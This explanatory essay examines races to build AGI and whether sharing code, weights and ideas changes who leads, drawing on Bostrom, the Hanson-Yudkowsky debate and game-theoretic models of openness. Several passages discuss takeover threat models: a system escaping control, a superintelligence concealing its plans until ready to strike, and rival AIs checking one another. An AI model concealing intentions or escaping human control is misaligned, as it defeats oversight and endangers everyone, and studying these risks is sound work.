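# Races to build artificial general intelligence, and whether sharing code decides who gets ahead

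## What developers compete for, and what they can share or withhold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build one, and governments have a stake in which of them succeeds and when.

Under this definition, careful people could disagree about who had reached AGI, and when. Present models beat most people at some intellectual tasks and do badly at others, and which model is ahead depends on the measure. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently of their makers, launched a new version of its general index, which combines nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, came first on three of them, and five other models split the remaining six.

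### Why arriving first might pay

A race is a competition in which arriving before rivals brings a reward that arriving later does not. Two bakeries on the same street compete, but they are not in a race, because neither gains much from opening a month before the other. Suppose a developer reaches AGI on a given date. Let F be what it gains if no rival has reached AGI yet, and S what it gains if a rival already has. The competition is a race when F is greater than S, and a developer should be willing to give up at most F − S to come first.

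Revenue is the most obvious source of such a difference. Developers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and the best model can be expensive to use. In the October index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 58, and cost $10.04 per test task. GPT-6.1 Sol, from the American company OpenAI, scored 55 and cost $1.27. Some of that eightfold gap may reflect how much text each model writes rather than a premium for quality. The advantage is also short-lived. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that three weeks later, OpenAI's cheaper new model matched the score of the company's previous flagship at about 15% of the cost per task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), noted that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have a short monopoly until others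 copy it, even when no law stops them.

For a state, S may be negative, because coming second means facing a rival that already has the technology. Bostrom lists autonomous weapons and cyberattacks among the possible military uses. He also considers an AI system so far ahead of all others that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", which roughly means that whoever controls it can get their way against everybody else, though no human would hold that advantage if the system escaped control.

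Unlike most other products, AGI could do AI research, and so help to build its own successor. This could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose capability, on some scale, doubles every six months, and a follower reaches each level three months after the leader. The follower then has about 71% of the leader's capability at any moment. Now suppose that AI systems doing research cut the doubling time to one month. Once the leader has kept up that pace for three months, a follower still three months behind has one eighth of the leader's capability. The lag itself grows only if something else happens, for instance if the leader hides its new methods, or uses its extra revenue to buy chips that the follower then cannot get.

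Ordinary leads have so far been much less decisive than this. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped its capabilities index for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4's year in front brought OpenAI customers and fame, but it did not shut out Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 headed Artificial Analysis' ranking in November 2026. Today's competition is a race in that companies that arrive early earn more for a while. It would become a more alarming race if AI-run research or military power turned a lead of months into one that rivals could not reverse, which has not happened yet.

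### What goes into a model

A frontier developer is a company or state project whose models are among the most capable at a given time. Its staff turn research ideas about how to design and train a model into code, then run that code on a very large amount of data. This training run takes a lot of compute (chips, data centres and electricity). The run adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and the weights are the finished product. Ideas, code, data and compute differ in how easily a rival could copy them and how well their owner can hide them.

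| Input | Can a rival copy it at almost no cost? | Can the owner hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Yes, once somebody explains them, though making them work takes effort | Yes, until staff talk or leave |
| Training code | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Yes, given access to the files | Yes, apart from what anyone can collect from the web |
| Weights | Yes | Yes, even while customers use the model |
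| Compute | No | In part: outsiders can see a data centre, but not what it is computing |
| Skilled staff | No | Poorly: people's employers are seldom secret, though what they know may be |

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everybody else. Bostrom applies the term to software and to knowledge about algorithms, and it also fits data and weights. A developer can share any of these and still have all of it. Compute and staff are rival. A company can rent out its chips, and Bostrom imagines a laboratory hiring out its employees as consultants to other groups working on similar problems, but a developer has to do without its chips or staff while others have them.

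A trained model's weights cost little to copy. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can hold all 816 billion weights of Meta's model. Anyone who downloads the weights has the same model as Meta, without paying for the training run. Running a model can take far more hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need more than three times the memory at the same precision. Serving it to millions of customers would take a data centre, so those who own chips still have an advantage when weights are free.

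Unless someone steals the weights, a developer can easily keep them secret while letting customers use the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes models that customers use through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, or an interface that other software can call. In each case, the customer sends a request to OpenAI's computers and gets an answer back without receiving the weights.

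Ideas are harder to keep secret than code. Bostrom describes staff and interns moving between laboratories as an important way that ideas spread. An engineer who changes employer brings years of knowledge about what worked and what failed. The new employer can therefore learn ideas that were never published, though it still has to rebuild the code.

Data is hard to classify in the table. The files are as easy to copy as any others, yet Bostrom names unequal access to data and computation as the main thing that would still separate developers who all had the same source code. Access to data can remain unequal because some data comes only from running a particular business. For example, Amazon (2026) tested its model Ergo on tasks from its own operations, ranging from retail to chip design, and kept those tasks out of the training data so that the test would be fair. Copying such material for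 a competitor would cost Amazon nothing, but a competitor without Amazon's shops and warehouses could not easily collect it.

### Degrees of openness

Bostrom describes openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. As an extreme example, he imagines a laboratory with webcams and microphones that are always on, so that outsiders can listen to research conversations and management meetings. In practice, developers choose among more modest steps.

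A published paper shares ideas, but readers still have to write the code, gather the data and pay for the training run, and the paper may leave out the details that took most of the researchers' time. A developer that releases open weights publishes the trained model's numerical parameters, usually without the training code or data. Others can then run the model on their own machines and adapt it by training it further on their own material, but they cannot learn from the weights alone how to make a better model. Open source means publishing the code, and in the full sense also the methods and data, so that anyone can use and change them. A rival with enough compute could then repeat the whole process and try to improve on it.

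Many people use the last two terms interchangeably. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, for example, explicitly counts a model as open source if anyone can download its weights. The company's openness score separates the two, with up to six points for availability (access to the model and the terms of its licence) and up to twelve for transparency (the methods, the data and the training code). A developer that releases its weights on the most generous terms but explains nothing about how it made them gets at most a third of the points.

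A developer that would rather keep an advantage has three main tools. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from using an invention. The state grants it in return for publication of the invention so, as Bostrom observes, a laboratory can be open about its research and still patent it. A restrictive licence limits what others may do with something the developer has published. Meta released Muse Spark Open under a licence "with limited commercial terms", which lets many developers, but by implication not all, use the model free of charge.

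What leading developers share has changed a good deal since 2017, when Bostrom described most of them as fairly open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences then, and sometimes released the code. OpenAI, which was new, had made openness part of its brand. In Epoch AI's *Models* listing from September 2026, the ten highest-ranked models, six from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, all have closed weights.

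### The field in December 2026

Three American companies make the strongest models on sale, and none of them publishes those models' weights. In mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points. A day later Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored slightly higher than Carbon. Other developers have come close at times. In July, using an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories above 50 points, up from two in early June, including Meta, Moonshot and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Most of the leading developers that do publish weights are Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models from early December, puts Moonshot's Kimi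 K3.1 Pro first with 47 points, and Tencent, InclusionAI and DeepSeek between 32 and 35. Z AI, Alibaba, Xiaomi, StepFun and MiniMax also publish weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that Kimi is about three months behind the best closed models. The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, which scored 38 and came out on 1 December, less than seven weeks after Meta claimed that Muse Spark Open was the strongest. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta wants to keep a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

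### Two questions

The companies are close together in the race, and several of them give away what others keep secret. Ideas, code, data and weights can pass from one developer to another at almost no cost, while chips and people cannot. Whether developers share the copyable inputs, patent them or keep them secret might decide who reaches AGI first and by how long, or it might matter little compared with the size of each developer's data centres.

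The other question is what happens to safety, the work of making sure that a system does what its makers intend and does no serious harm. That work takes time, staff and compute, and a developer that fears coming second has a reason to use all of them to go faster instead. Bostrom thought that sharing bears on both questions, because it would bring rivals closer together, and a leader with rivals close behind would find it harder to stop and fix a problem.

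## The argument over whether shared code keeps rivals level

In late 2008, long before any project came close to AGI, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether sharing would keep AI projects level. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts; "foom" was their word for a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities. Both men expected machine intelligence to transform the economy very quickly once it arrived. Hanson thought many projects would advance together because they would learn from one another, while Yudkowsky thought one project, or even one AI system, could pull far ahead of the rest.

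### One secretive team or a large community

Hanson started with an imaginary company called UberTool, which builds tools that help its staff build better tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan could work. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals early versions of hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw before almost anyone that computers could help people improve computers, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

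Hanson then listed what determines how far the best firm in a market leads the rest. The gap grows if firms start with unequal resources, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if information leaks between firms. Shared standards make the leaks more useful, since an engineer who overhears how a rival solved a problem can use the answer only if her own product works in a similar way. Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas many competitors survived the arrival of farming and industry. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the two later cases.

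Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He wrote that a competitor gets further ahead if it can quickly turn its output into input for the next round, as an AI system that improves its own code would. He also expected competitors to share more when they have similar values, and when the reward grows gradually instead of going to whoever arrives first. Both men agreed that sharing narrows gaps, but they disagreed about whether AI projects would have anything they could usefully share.

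Yudkowsky doubted that shared code would keep rivals level. He argued that if two AI systems each form their own concept of an apple and build further thoughts on it, those thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", so neither system can simply pass its knowledge to the other. He expected this to be a problem even for two systems with the same design, and a much worse one for systems with different designs. Improvements would be as hard to trade as knowledge, because a change that helps one program may not fit into another. In 2008 nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new chess program or data-mining algorithm, because it was easier to let the new program learn everything again. If that remained true, an AI system that found a way to improve itself would keep the benefit, and the benefits would compound. Yudkowsky thought that such a system might get far ahead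 of everything else within weeks or even hours.

Hanson replied on 6 December 2008 in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He said that almost every new technology starts out in a wide variety of styles, and that people later settle on one that seems obvious in hindsight. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for mail were once serious proposals. He argued that AI researchers used incompatible designs because they were more interested in writing papers than in making real systems, while companies that sell software try much harder to match standards. He also thought that an AI system would need an enormous amount of knowledge, more than a loner could collect. Yudkowsky challenged this by asking whether human babies learn from raw data. Hanson answered that genes and parents both steer a baby's attention towards useful patterns, and that a machine would likewise have to inherit a large part of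 what people already know.

### How the predictions turned out

Hanson was right about standards. Most leading language models use some version of the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text. Anyone who reads about such an improvement can try it on their own model. Hanson was also closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about hardware. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's with the right algorithms. Progress since then has depended on huge increases in compute, which a small team cannot obtain overnight.

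Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades writing common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements. Hanson admired Cyc and expected serious AI projects to import its contents, but none of today's leading models needs them. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and a clever mathematical design, and developers have since made much progress with roughly that approach. But their raw data consists largely of human writing, so the models did inherit a large part of human knowledge, as Hanson said they must.

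About fifteen years later, people who revisited the debate disagreed about who had won the argument over trade between AI systems. Some pointed out that developers routinely attach a trained language model to a trained image model, and that averaging the weights of two models can combine what they have learned. Others answered that averaging works only when the two models started from the same weights and shared their early training, and that large developers usually train each new model from scratch. If two companies train their language models separately, training one model on the other's outputs is still the simplest way for it to learn from the other.

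On the evidence so far, Yudkowsky was roughly right that separately trained systems cannot share what they have learned with each other, but wrong to conclude that improvements would stay within the project that made them. Human engineers carry improvements between projects by reading papers, copying code and changing jobs, which has helped to keep leads short. If AI systems did most of the research inside one company, fewer people would know how the improvements worked, and the leaks that Hanson relied on might stop.

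### Four conditions for open code to protect anybody

Hanson made a forecast about sharing, while others have asked whether developers *should* share. An online exchange from around 2010 contains most of the arguments people still use. A critic of open-source AGI began by saying that people can run published source code as well as check it for errors. If a project publishes the code of an AGI that is almost ready, the critic argued, many groups instead of one will decide whether it is safe enough to launch, some after changing its goals, and the hastiest group will win.

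An advocate of open source replied that there would be a race with or without shared code, but that sharing would at least make it harder for one participant to get far ahead and stay there. The advocate was most afraid of a disreputable organisation doing this. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has since questioned the kind of assumption behind the claim that a race would happen anyway. People may race because they believe that winning is all-important, even if it isn't. Sharing might also make coming first worth less, because the runner-up would receive the winner's code. In some formal models, full sharing slows a race for this reason.

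The critic answered that open code would protect people from a disreputable organisation only if four conditions held, and gave each a probability.

| Condition | Probability | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system suddenly improves itself far beyond the others | 0.4 | Whoever gets there first wins, even if everybody had the same code the day before |
| Rules on sharing are strict enough that no bad organisation can add secret improvements to public code | 0.2 | A secretive project has everything that the others have, plus its own work |
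| Competing AI systems keep one another in check at every stage of their development | 0.05 | One system or alliance overpowers the rest |
| Nobody can make an AI system more powerful by being less careful about whether it keeps its original goals | 0.5 | Careless developers have an advantage over careful ones |

If the four conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500. But they are probably not independent, because it is hard to see how AI systems could keep one another in check if one of them could suddenly leap ahead. If a lasting balance of power is possible only without such leaps, the chance of having both the balance and no leaps is 0.05 instead of 0.02, and the chance of all four conditions rises to 0.005. However the conditions are related, the chance of all four cannot be higher than 0.05, the smallest of the four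 numbers. The critic's pessimism therefore rests mainly on the low odds of a stable balance of power, which the critic stated without arguing for them.

The advocate disagreed with most of this, but thought the critic too optimistic about secrecy. The critic had allowed a 20% chance that rules on sharing would work well enough, whereas the advocate fully expected some organisations to keep their code secret. Taken alone, this lowers the combined probability of the four conditions even further. But the advocate had claimed only that open code helps to defend against a bad organisation, not that it guarantees protection. Suppose that sharing cuts the chance of a takeover by such an organisation from 30% to 20%. That is a real benefit even if the four conditions will almost certainly not all hold. But suppose that sharing also raises the chance that somebody hastily launches a dangerous system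 from 10% to 25%. If the two disasters are equally bad, sharing then does more harm than good. Whether sharing helps overall depends on the sizes of these two changes, which neither person tried to estimate.

### Forking as a defence

The advocate's main example came from ordinary software. People who dislike how the owner of an open-source program runs it can copy the code and continue on their own, which programmers call forking. Customers of a company that keeps its code secret cannot do this. The developers of the office suite OpenOffice had recently used its code to start LibreOffice because they feared that OpenOffice's new owner, Oracle, would treat users badly.

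The critic had two objections. First, open-source projects might be better behaved only because organisations that want to exploit people don't publish their code. Second, a fork lets you run good software yourself, but it doesn't stop others from running software that harms you. LibreOffice users could have ignored OpenOffice if Oracle had ruined it, but nobody could ignore a hostile AGI in the same way.

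The advocate replied that having good software is itself a defence, because a capable AI system can help you anticipate and prepare for attacks. This is plausible for some dangers. For example, a website's owner can use a program that finds software flaws to fix them before an attacker uses the same program to break in. The argument is weaker when an attack costs much less than the defence against it. Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is inexpensive to engineer but extremely expensive to guard against. If a hundred groups can make it and one does, having the same tools does little to protect the other ninety-nine.

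A defender also needs time. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that a superintelligent system planning to take over would avoid alarming anyone until it was ready to strike. If so, people who plan to wait for a first, smaller disaster before they restrict open models may never see one. Forking would then help only those who had built their defences in advance and had the hardware to run them.

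### Sharing as a sign of good intentions

The advocate of open source had another argument, which doesn't depend on defence. Well-meaning developers want to find one another and cooperate, so that together they reach AGI before the others. Any developer can claim good intentions, but sharing valuable code means giving up an advantage, so a developer that does it shows that it can be trusted. A developer that keeps secrets looks selfish and gets no help. Bad developers can read the shared code too, but the advocate thought that this would not make up for being left out of the cooperating group.

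Sharing code works as a costly signal of good intentions only if ruthless developers lose more by sharing than well-meaning ones do. Suppose belonging to the network is worth 10 to any developer. A well-meaning developer loses 4 by sharing, and a ruthless one loses 12 because it was counting on a monopoly. The well-meaning developer shares and the ruthless one doesn't, so everybody can tell them apart. But if the ruthless developer can get away with publishing last year's work and keeping this year's, its loss might fall to 8. Then it shares too, and nobody can tell the two apart by whether they share.

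Sharing can also help a company recruit. Willison (2024) reprints a passage by Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, who called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". He also thought it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. A company that publishes to attract good researchers may have good intentions, but its publications are not evidence of them.

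Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that open-source design would set a tone of cooperation in the political debate about AI, and would reassure the public that they and the experts they trust had a part in the decisions. This requires little sacrifice from the developer, since outsiders only need to be able to see what it is doing. This reason for openness would hold even if shared code did nothing to keep rivals level.

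Despite their enthusiasm, the advocate in the 2010 exchange thought it fairly likely that the first machine intelligence would be secret code on a server, protected by patents. Apart from the patents, which a company hardly needs if nobody can see its code, this describes well how Anthropic and OpenAI sell their best models today.

### OpenAI's plan and the problem of hardware

When OpenAI started in December 2015, its founders gave much the same reason for openness as the advocate had. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a critical essay, quotes an interview with one of them, Sam Altman, who wanted AI to be freely available to everyone instead of belonging to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He expected that OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, but said that it would be open source and usable by everybody. He added that people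 who adapted the work would not have to share the result. A rival could therefore have combined everything OpenAI published with secret improvements of its own, as the critic had feared five years earlier.

Sutskever's passage describes the worst case, in which an AI system can improve itself very fast once it reaches a certain level, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. If OpenAI then publishes everything, it becomes easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe one. The danger comes from a reckless group that already has the data centres and lacks only the ideas, since a group that cannot afford to train or run the system gains less from the code.

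Hibbard took up this worry in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He thought very fast self-improvement unlikely, because intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing resources, and a system has to interact with the world to gain knowledge. Both the computing and the interaction would make an early human-level system hard to hide. He thought governments could then use AI to help find and stop secret projects, under pressure from a public that wanted transparency. Part of this argument still holds, since frontier training now takes data centres that are hard to hide, though it isn't hard to hide what runs inside them. But Hibbard's plan doesn't help if the secret project belongs to the government.

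### What is left when everybody has the same algorithms

Bostrom expected openness to bring more developers close to the front, but not to make them all level, because developers with the same code would still differ in compute and data.

Sharing can change who leads, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer's performance equals its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Company A has 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 5, for a performance of 50. Company B has 20 units of compute but an efficiency of 1, for a performance of 20. A small laboratory has 1 unit of compute and an efficiency of 1, for a performance of 1. When A publishes its methods, B rises to 100 and overtakes A. The laboratory rises to 5, so A's performance is now ten times the laboratory's instead of fifty, but B's is twenty times the laboratory's.

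People who campaign for openness disagree about how much this matters. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that if governments restrict open models, only groups rich enough to train a model or immoral enough to steal one will have access to the most powerful technology, and that these groups could become more powerful than any state. Releasing weights meets part of this concern, but recipients still need chips to build the next model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) calls for a research commons shared between universities, companies and the public sector, with compute on the scale of the leading developers. He accepts that even a well-funded commons would not match their budgets.

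Bostrom expected a tighter race to be bad for safety, partly because a leader with rivals close behind cannot easily pause. He imagines a developer that has a fully working AI system but needs another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. If the developer is a year ahead, it can do this work and still be first. But the best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by only about three months, and with a lead that short, a rival that keeps going will pass the developer halfway through the pause.

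The leader also cannot use a safer but less capable system without falling behind. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with ten times as much compute as its nearest rival, and methods that are ten times as efficient, could run the safe AI and still match the speed of the rival's unsafe one. If it has published its methods, it keeps only its tenfold advantage in compute, and its safe system is ten times slower than the rival's unsafe one.

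A larger field makes both problems worse, because it takes only one developer to go ahead without safeguards. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. Twenty developers would also find it harder than three to agree not to.

In one version of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of how AI might develop, developers slow down. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* points out that open models may be especially risky in that version. Its author worries about what countries such as North Korea, Iran or Russia could do with open models only a year behind the best ones, particularly if they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power. A pause by the leading companies would not stop others from using and improving models that are already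 public, so those companies would have to count open models among their rivals when deciding how long they could pause.

### The arithmetic of the last idea

Bostrom weighs these drawbacks against a possible benefit. In a tighter race, one developer is less likely to become powerful enough to keep all the benefits of AI for itself. Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, gave this as a reason for starting the company. But Bostrom also notes that openness could make a small group more likely to gain control of the future, and uses a simple model to explain why.

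Suppose that somebody needs k key ideas to build an AGI, and that each idea comes to a researcher at a rate r per year, independently of the others. After y years, a person working alone has had any particular idea with probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and has had all k of them with probability p^k. A group of n people who tell one another everything has had any particular idea with probability

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

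and all of them with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the loner.

Take ry = 0.1 and a group of ten. Then p is 0.095 and q is 0.632.

| Key ideas needed | Loner's chance | Group's chance | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 3 | 0.086% | 25% | about 290 times |

The group has only ten times as many people as the loner, but when three ideas are needed, it is about 290 times as likely to have them all. This is because the group's ideas can come from different people, while the loner must have all three.

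Open publication gives outsiders the same benefit. If two of the three ideas are already in published papers, everybody needs only the last one, and the group's advantage falls from 290 times to 6.6 times. In a field with one group of ten and ninety loners, if nobody publishes, the group has a 25% chance of finding all three ideas in the period, and there is about a 7.5% chance that at least one loner does. If the first two ideas are public, each of the hundred people is equally likely to find the third one first, so there is a 90% chance that it comes from a loner.

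The person who finds the last idea gains a lasting advantage only by keeping it secret. If the loner publishes it as promptly as everyone published the other two, the whole field gets it at the same time. So the danger Bostrom describes arises when a field is open until the final step and then somebody stops sharing. He also assumes that the world already has enough hardware, so that a good enough idea is sufficient, whereas a loner who had the last idea today would still need a data centre to train the model.

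Bostrom himself calls the model too simple to be realistic, and he also considers the opposite case. If compute is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms gives more influence to whoever can buy chips, generally existing governments and wealthy companies, since money buys computing power much more reliably than breakthroughs. Someone who trusts existing institutions more than a lucky laboratory might see this as a reason for openness. In 2016 Bostrom couldn't tell whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck. The cost of frontier training now suggests hardware, though a sufficiently efficient new method could change that.

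### Many AI systems with the same flaw

Some defenders of openness instead accept that there will be many powerful AI systems, and hope that if one goes wrong, the others, still under human control, can contain it. The critic in 2010 gave this balance of power odds of one in twenty.

Bostrom was doubtful about it too. Having several AI systems doesn't ensure that any of them acts in people's interests, and he noted that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them. Also, if developers all build on the same public code, their systems may share a flaw and fail at the same time. A closed field would probably have fewer developers, but their designs would differ more. Bostrom therefore couldn't say whether openness would make AI systems more or less varied.

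Bostrom saw a stronger case for openness in what outsiders can contribute to safety. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because they get much clearer feedback on whether it works. Outsiders may correct this bias, and they may also care more about the public good than people whose income depends on the product. But safety researchers already tend to publish, so a general move towards openness might speed up other AI research more than theirs. Bostrom concluded that openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is probably good. He was much more worried about openness of source code and scientific results, because of its effect on the race.

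He also hoped that sharing early on might commit developers to sharing later. If they all expected to benefit from AGI even after losing the race, they would have less reason to put speed before safety. OpenAI's retreat from its early openness is discouraging on this point.

*Against the Open Source / Closed Source Dichotomy* proposes a compromise in which a regulator would set standards, and organisations that met them would have to share code and other knowledge with one another but not with the public. Members would have less to gain from working alone, and reckless outsiders could not download the code. The plan answers the critic's fear of many hasty launches better than open source does. It would do less than open source to help a small laboratory that couldn't meet the standards, and it would not slow a developer that had enough chips and ideas of its own and preferred not to join.

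## When a developer gains by publishing its work

People who debate openness usually ask whether it would be good for the world, as Bostrom did. A developer deciding what to publish also has to ask whether it will gain on its rivals or lose ground to them. Outsiders may improve what it publishes, but rivals can use it too. Whether the developer gains overall depends on what it knows that its rivals don't, so a leading company and one far behind may reasonably make opposite choices.

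### A model of the choice

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, turned this trade-off into a game. Each developer has a position in the race, which is a number that stands for its scientific progress, and decides whether to open its model or keep it closed. Developer i's final position is

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

The term dᵢ is the position developer i reaches by its own work, and aᵢ is 1 if it opens its model and 0 if it doesn't. If it opens its model, it gains δᵢ from outsiders, who may fix bugs or build extensions, and whose good opinion makes hiring easier. The sum adds the Δⱼᵢ that developer i gains from each other developer j that opens its model.

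Each developer wants the largest possible margin over its best rival:

uᵢ = μᵢ − (the highest μⱼ among its rivals)

Opening adds δᵢ to the developer's own position, but it may also help the best rival. If the other developers' choices stay the same, a developer should open when

δᵢ > (best rival's position if i opens) − (best rival's position if i stays closed)

The best rival may not be the same company in both cases, because a release might lift one rival past another. If no developer could gain by changing its own choice alone, the choices form a Nash equilibrium.

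Some cases are easy. A developer should always open if it gains more from its release than any rival does, and never if every rival gains more than it does. (The paper prints two subscripts in this rule the wrong way round, but the rule follows from its definitions.)

### An example with three developers

Suppose company A is at position 10, B is at 9 and C is at 5. If C opens its model, it gains 1 from outsiders, while A gains 0.5 and B gains 0.8. If A opens its model, it also gains 1, but B gains 2 and C gains 4.

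| | A | B | C | Effect on the company that opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens | 10 | 9 | 5 | |
| Only C opens | 10.5 | 9.8 | 6 | C's gap to A shrinks from 5 to 4.5 |
| Only A opens | 11 | 11 | 9 | A's lead of 1 disappears |

C should open, because it rises by 1 while its best rival rises only from 10 to 10.5. A should stay closed, because its best rival, B, would rise from 9 to 11. C would gain even more than B, but this doesn't matter to A because C would still be behind B. B's best rival is A, so if B gains 1 by opening, it should open as long as A gains less than 1.

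Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that trailing developers have more reason to publish their work than leaders do. They assume that leaders learn little from a laggard's work, which is often reasonable, since leaders have probably discovered most of it already. But being far behind does not by itself justify publishing. If C had found a trick that would give A 1.5, C should keep it secret even though it trails A by 5.

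C's release doesn't change the order of the three companies, but it cuts A's lead over B from 1 to 0.7, because B had slightly more to learn. If four companies like C published their work, A would reach 12 and B 12.2, so B would take the lead without publishing anything. This calculation assumes that each release helps as much as the first. In practice the releases would share many ideas, and B would learn less from the fourth than from the first.

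If A had released its work, the three positions would have risen by 7 in total, with 6 going to the other two developers and only 1 to A. The paper gives a condition under which an equilibrium also produces the most total progress, but it is practically the same as the condition for being an equilibrium. It would imply that self-interested choices always lead to the most progress, and the example shows that they don't. As long as every gain is positive, total progress is highest when every developer releases its work.

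### Opening part of a model

In a second version of the game, each developer can choose any degree of openness between 0 and 1. Releasing the weights but not the training methods would be somewhere in between.

Suppose again that A, B and C are at 10, 9 and 5, but that opening fully would now add 1 to A, 0.5 to B and 5.5 to C. If A opens fully, it reaches 11 and C reaches 10.5, so A's margin is 0.5, compared with 1 if it stays closed. But if A opens only to degree 0.8, it reaches 10.8 while B and C both reach 9.4, and its margin grows to 1.4. The margin grows up to that point because B is A's closest rival and gains less than A does, and it shrinks afterward because C becomes the closest rival and gains much more. If A had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, it would publish nothing, even though a partial release would serve it best.

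The calculation assumes that a release to degree 0.8 gives everybody 80% of the benefit. A real developer can do better by publishing mainly the parts that help its rivals least.

*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) studies how developers choose their level of openness when a regulator has set a threshold for what counts as open source. Some of their models may be partly open but fall short of that threshold. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its rules, which saves them money they can spend on research. In the first example, A would open only if that saving were worth more than 1 to it, whereas C would open without it. Most of the benefit of such an exemption may go to developers that would have published anyway.

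Mladenovic and colleagues proved that the version with degrees of openness always has an equilibrium in which no developer chooses at random. In the all-or-nothing version, it can be very hard to determine whether such an equilibrium exists with any developer opening its work, because the number of combinations doubles with each developer added. This hardly matters for today's race, because ten developers have only 1,024 combinations of choices, which a computer can check almost instantly.

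### What the model leaves out

The formula has no term for safety. If a developer withholds an AI system because criminals might misuse it, the formula can represent that decision only as a smaller gain from opening the system. A release that puts everybody at risk also carries no penalty for the developer, as long as the developer's margin grows.

The paper describes the race as winner-takes-all, but the payoff in its model is a developer's margin. C improves its margin from −5 to −4.5 by publishing its work and still loses. If only the winner got anything, this improvement would be worthless unless it gave C a better chance of winning later. A leader 50 points ahead would also hardly mind losing one point, but in the model that loss lowers its payoff as much as it would for a leader 1 point ahead.

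Mladenovic and colleagues also assume that the gains are fixed and that every developer knows them in advance. But outsiders have limited time, so a developer that releases the tenth good open model of the year will probably get less help than the one that released the first. The paper suggests studying developers that are unsure what they or their rivals would gain.

Finally, developers in this analysis choose only once, whereas real ones release new models every few months and can see what rivals did with the last release. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) considers two periods instead of one. A developer that is sure to lose the second period does best by opening as much as it can in the first, because its profit is then proportional to 1 + η, where η is its degree of openness. Going from η = 0 to η = 0.5 raises that profit by half. A developer that could still win has to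 consider how its openness in the first period will affect the second. The paper therefore reaches a similar conclusion about laggards, but based on profit rather than scientific progress.

### Reasons that have little to do with the race

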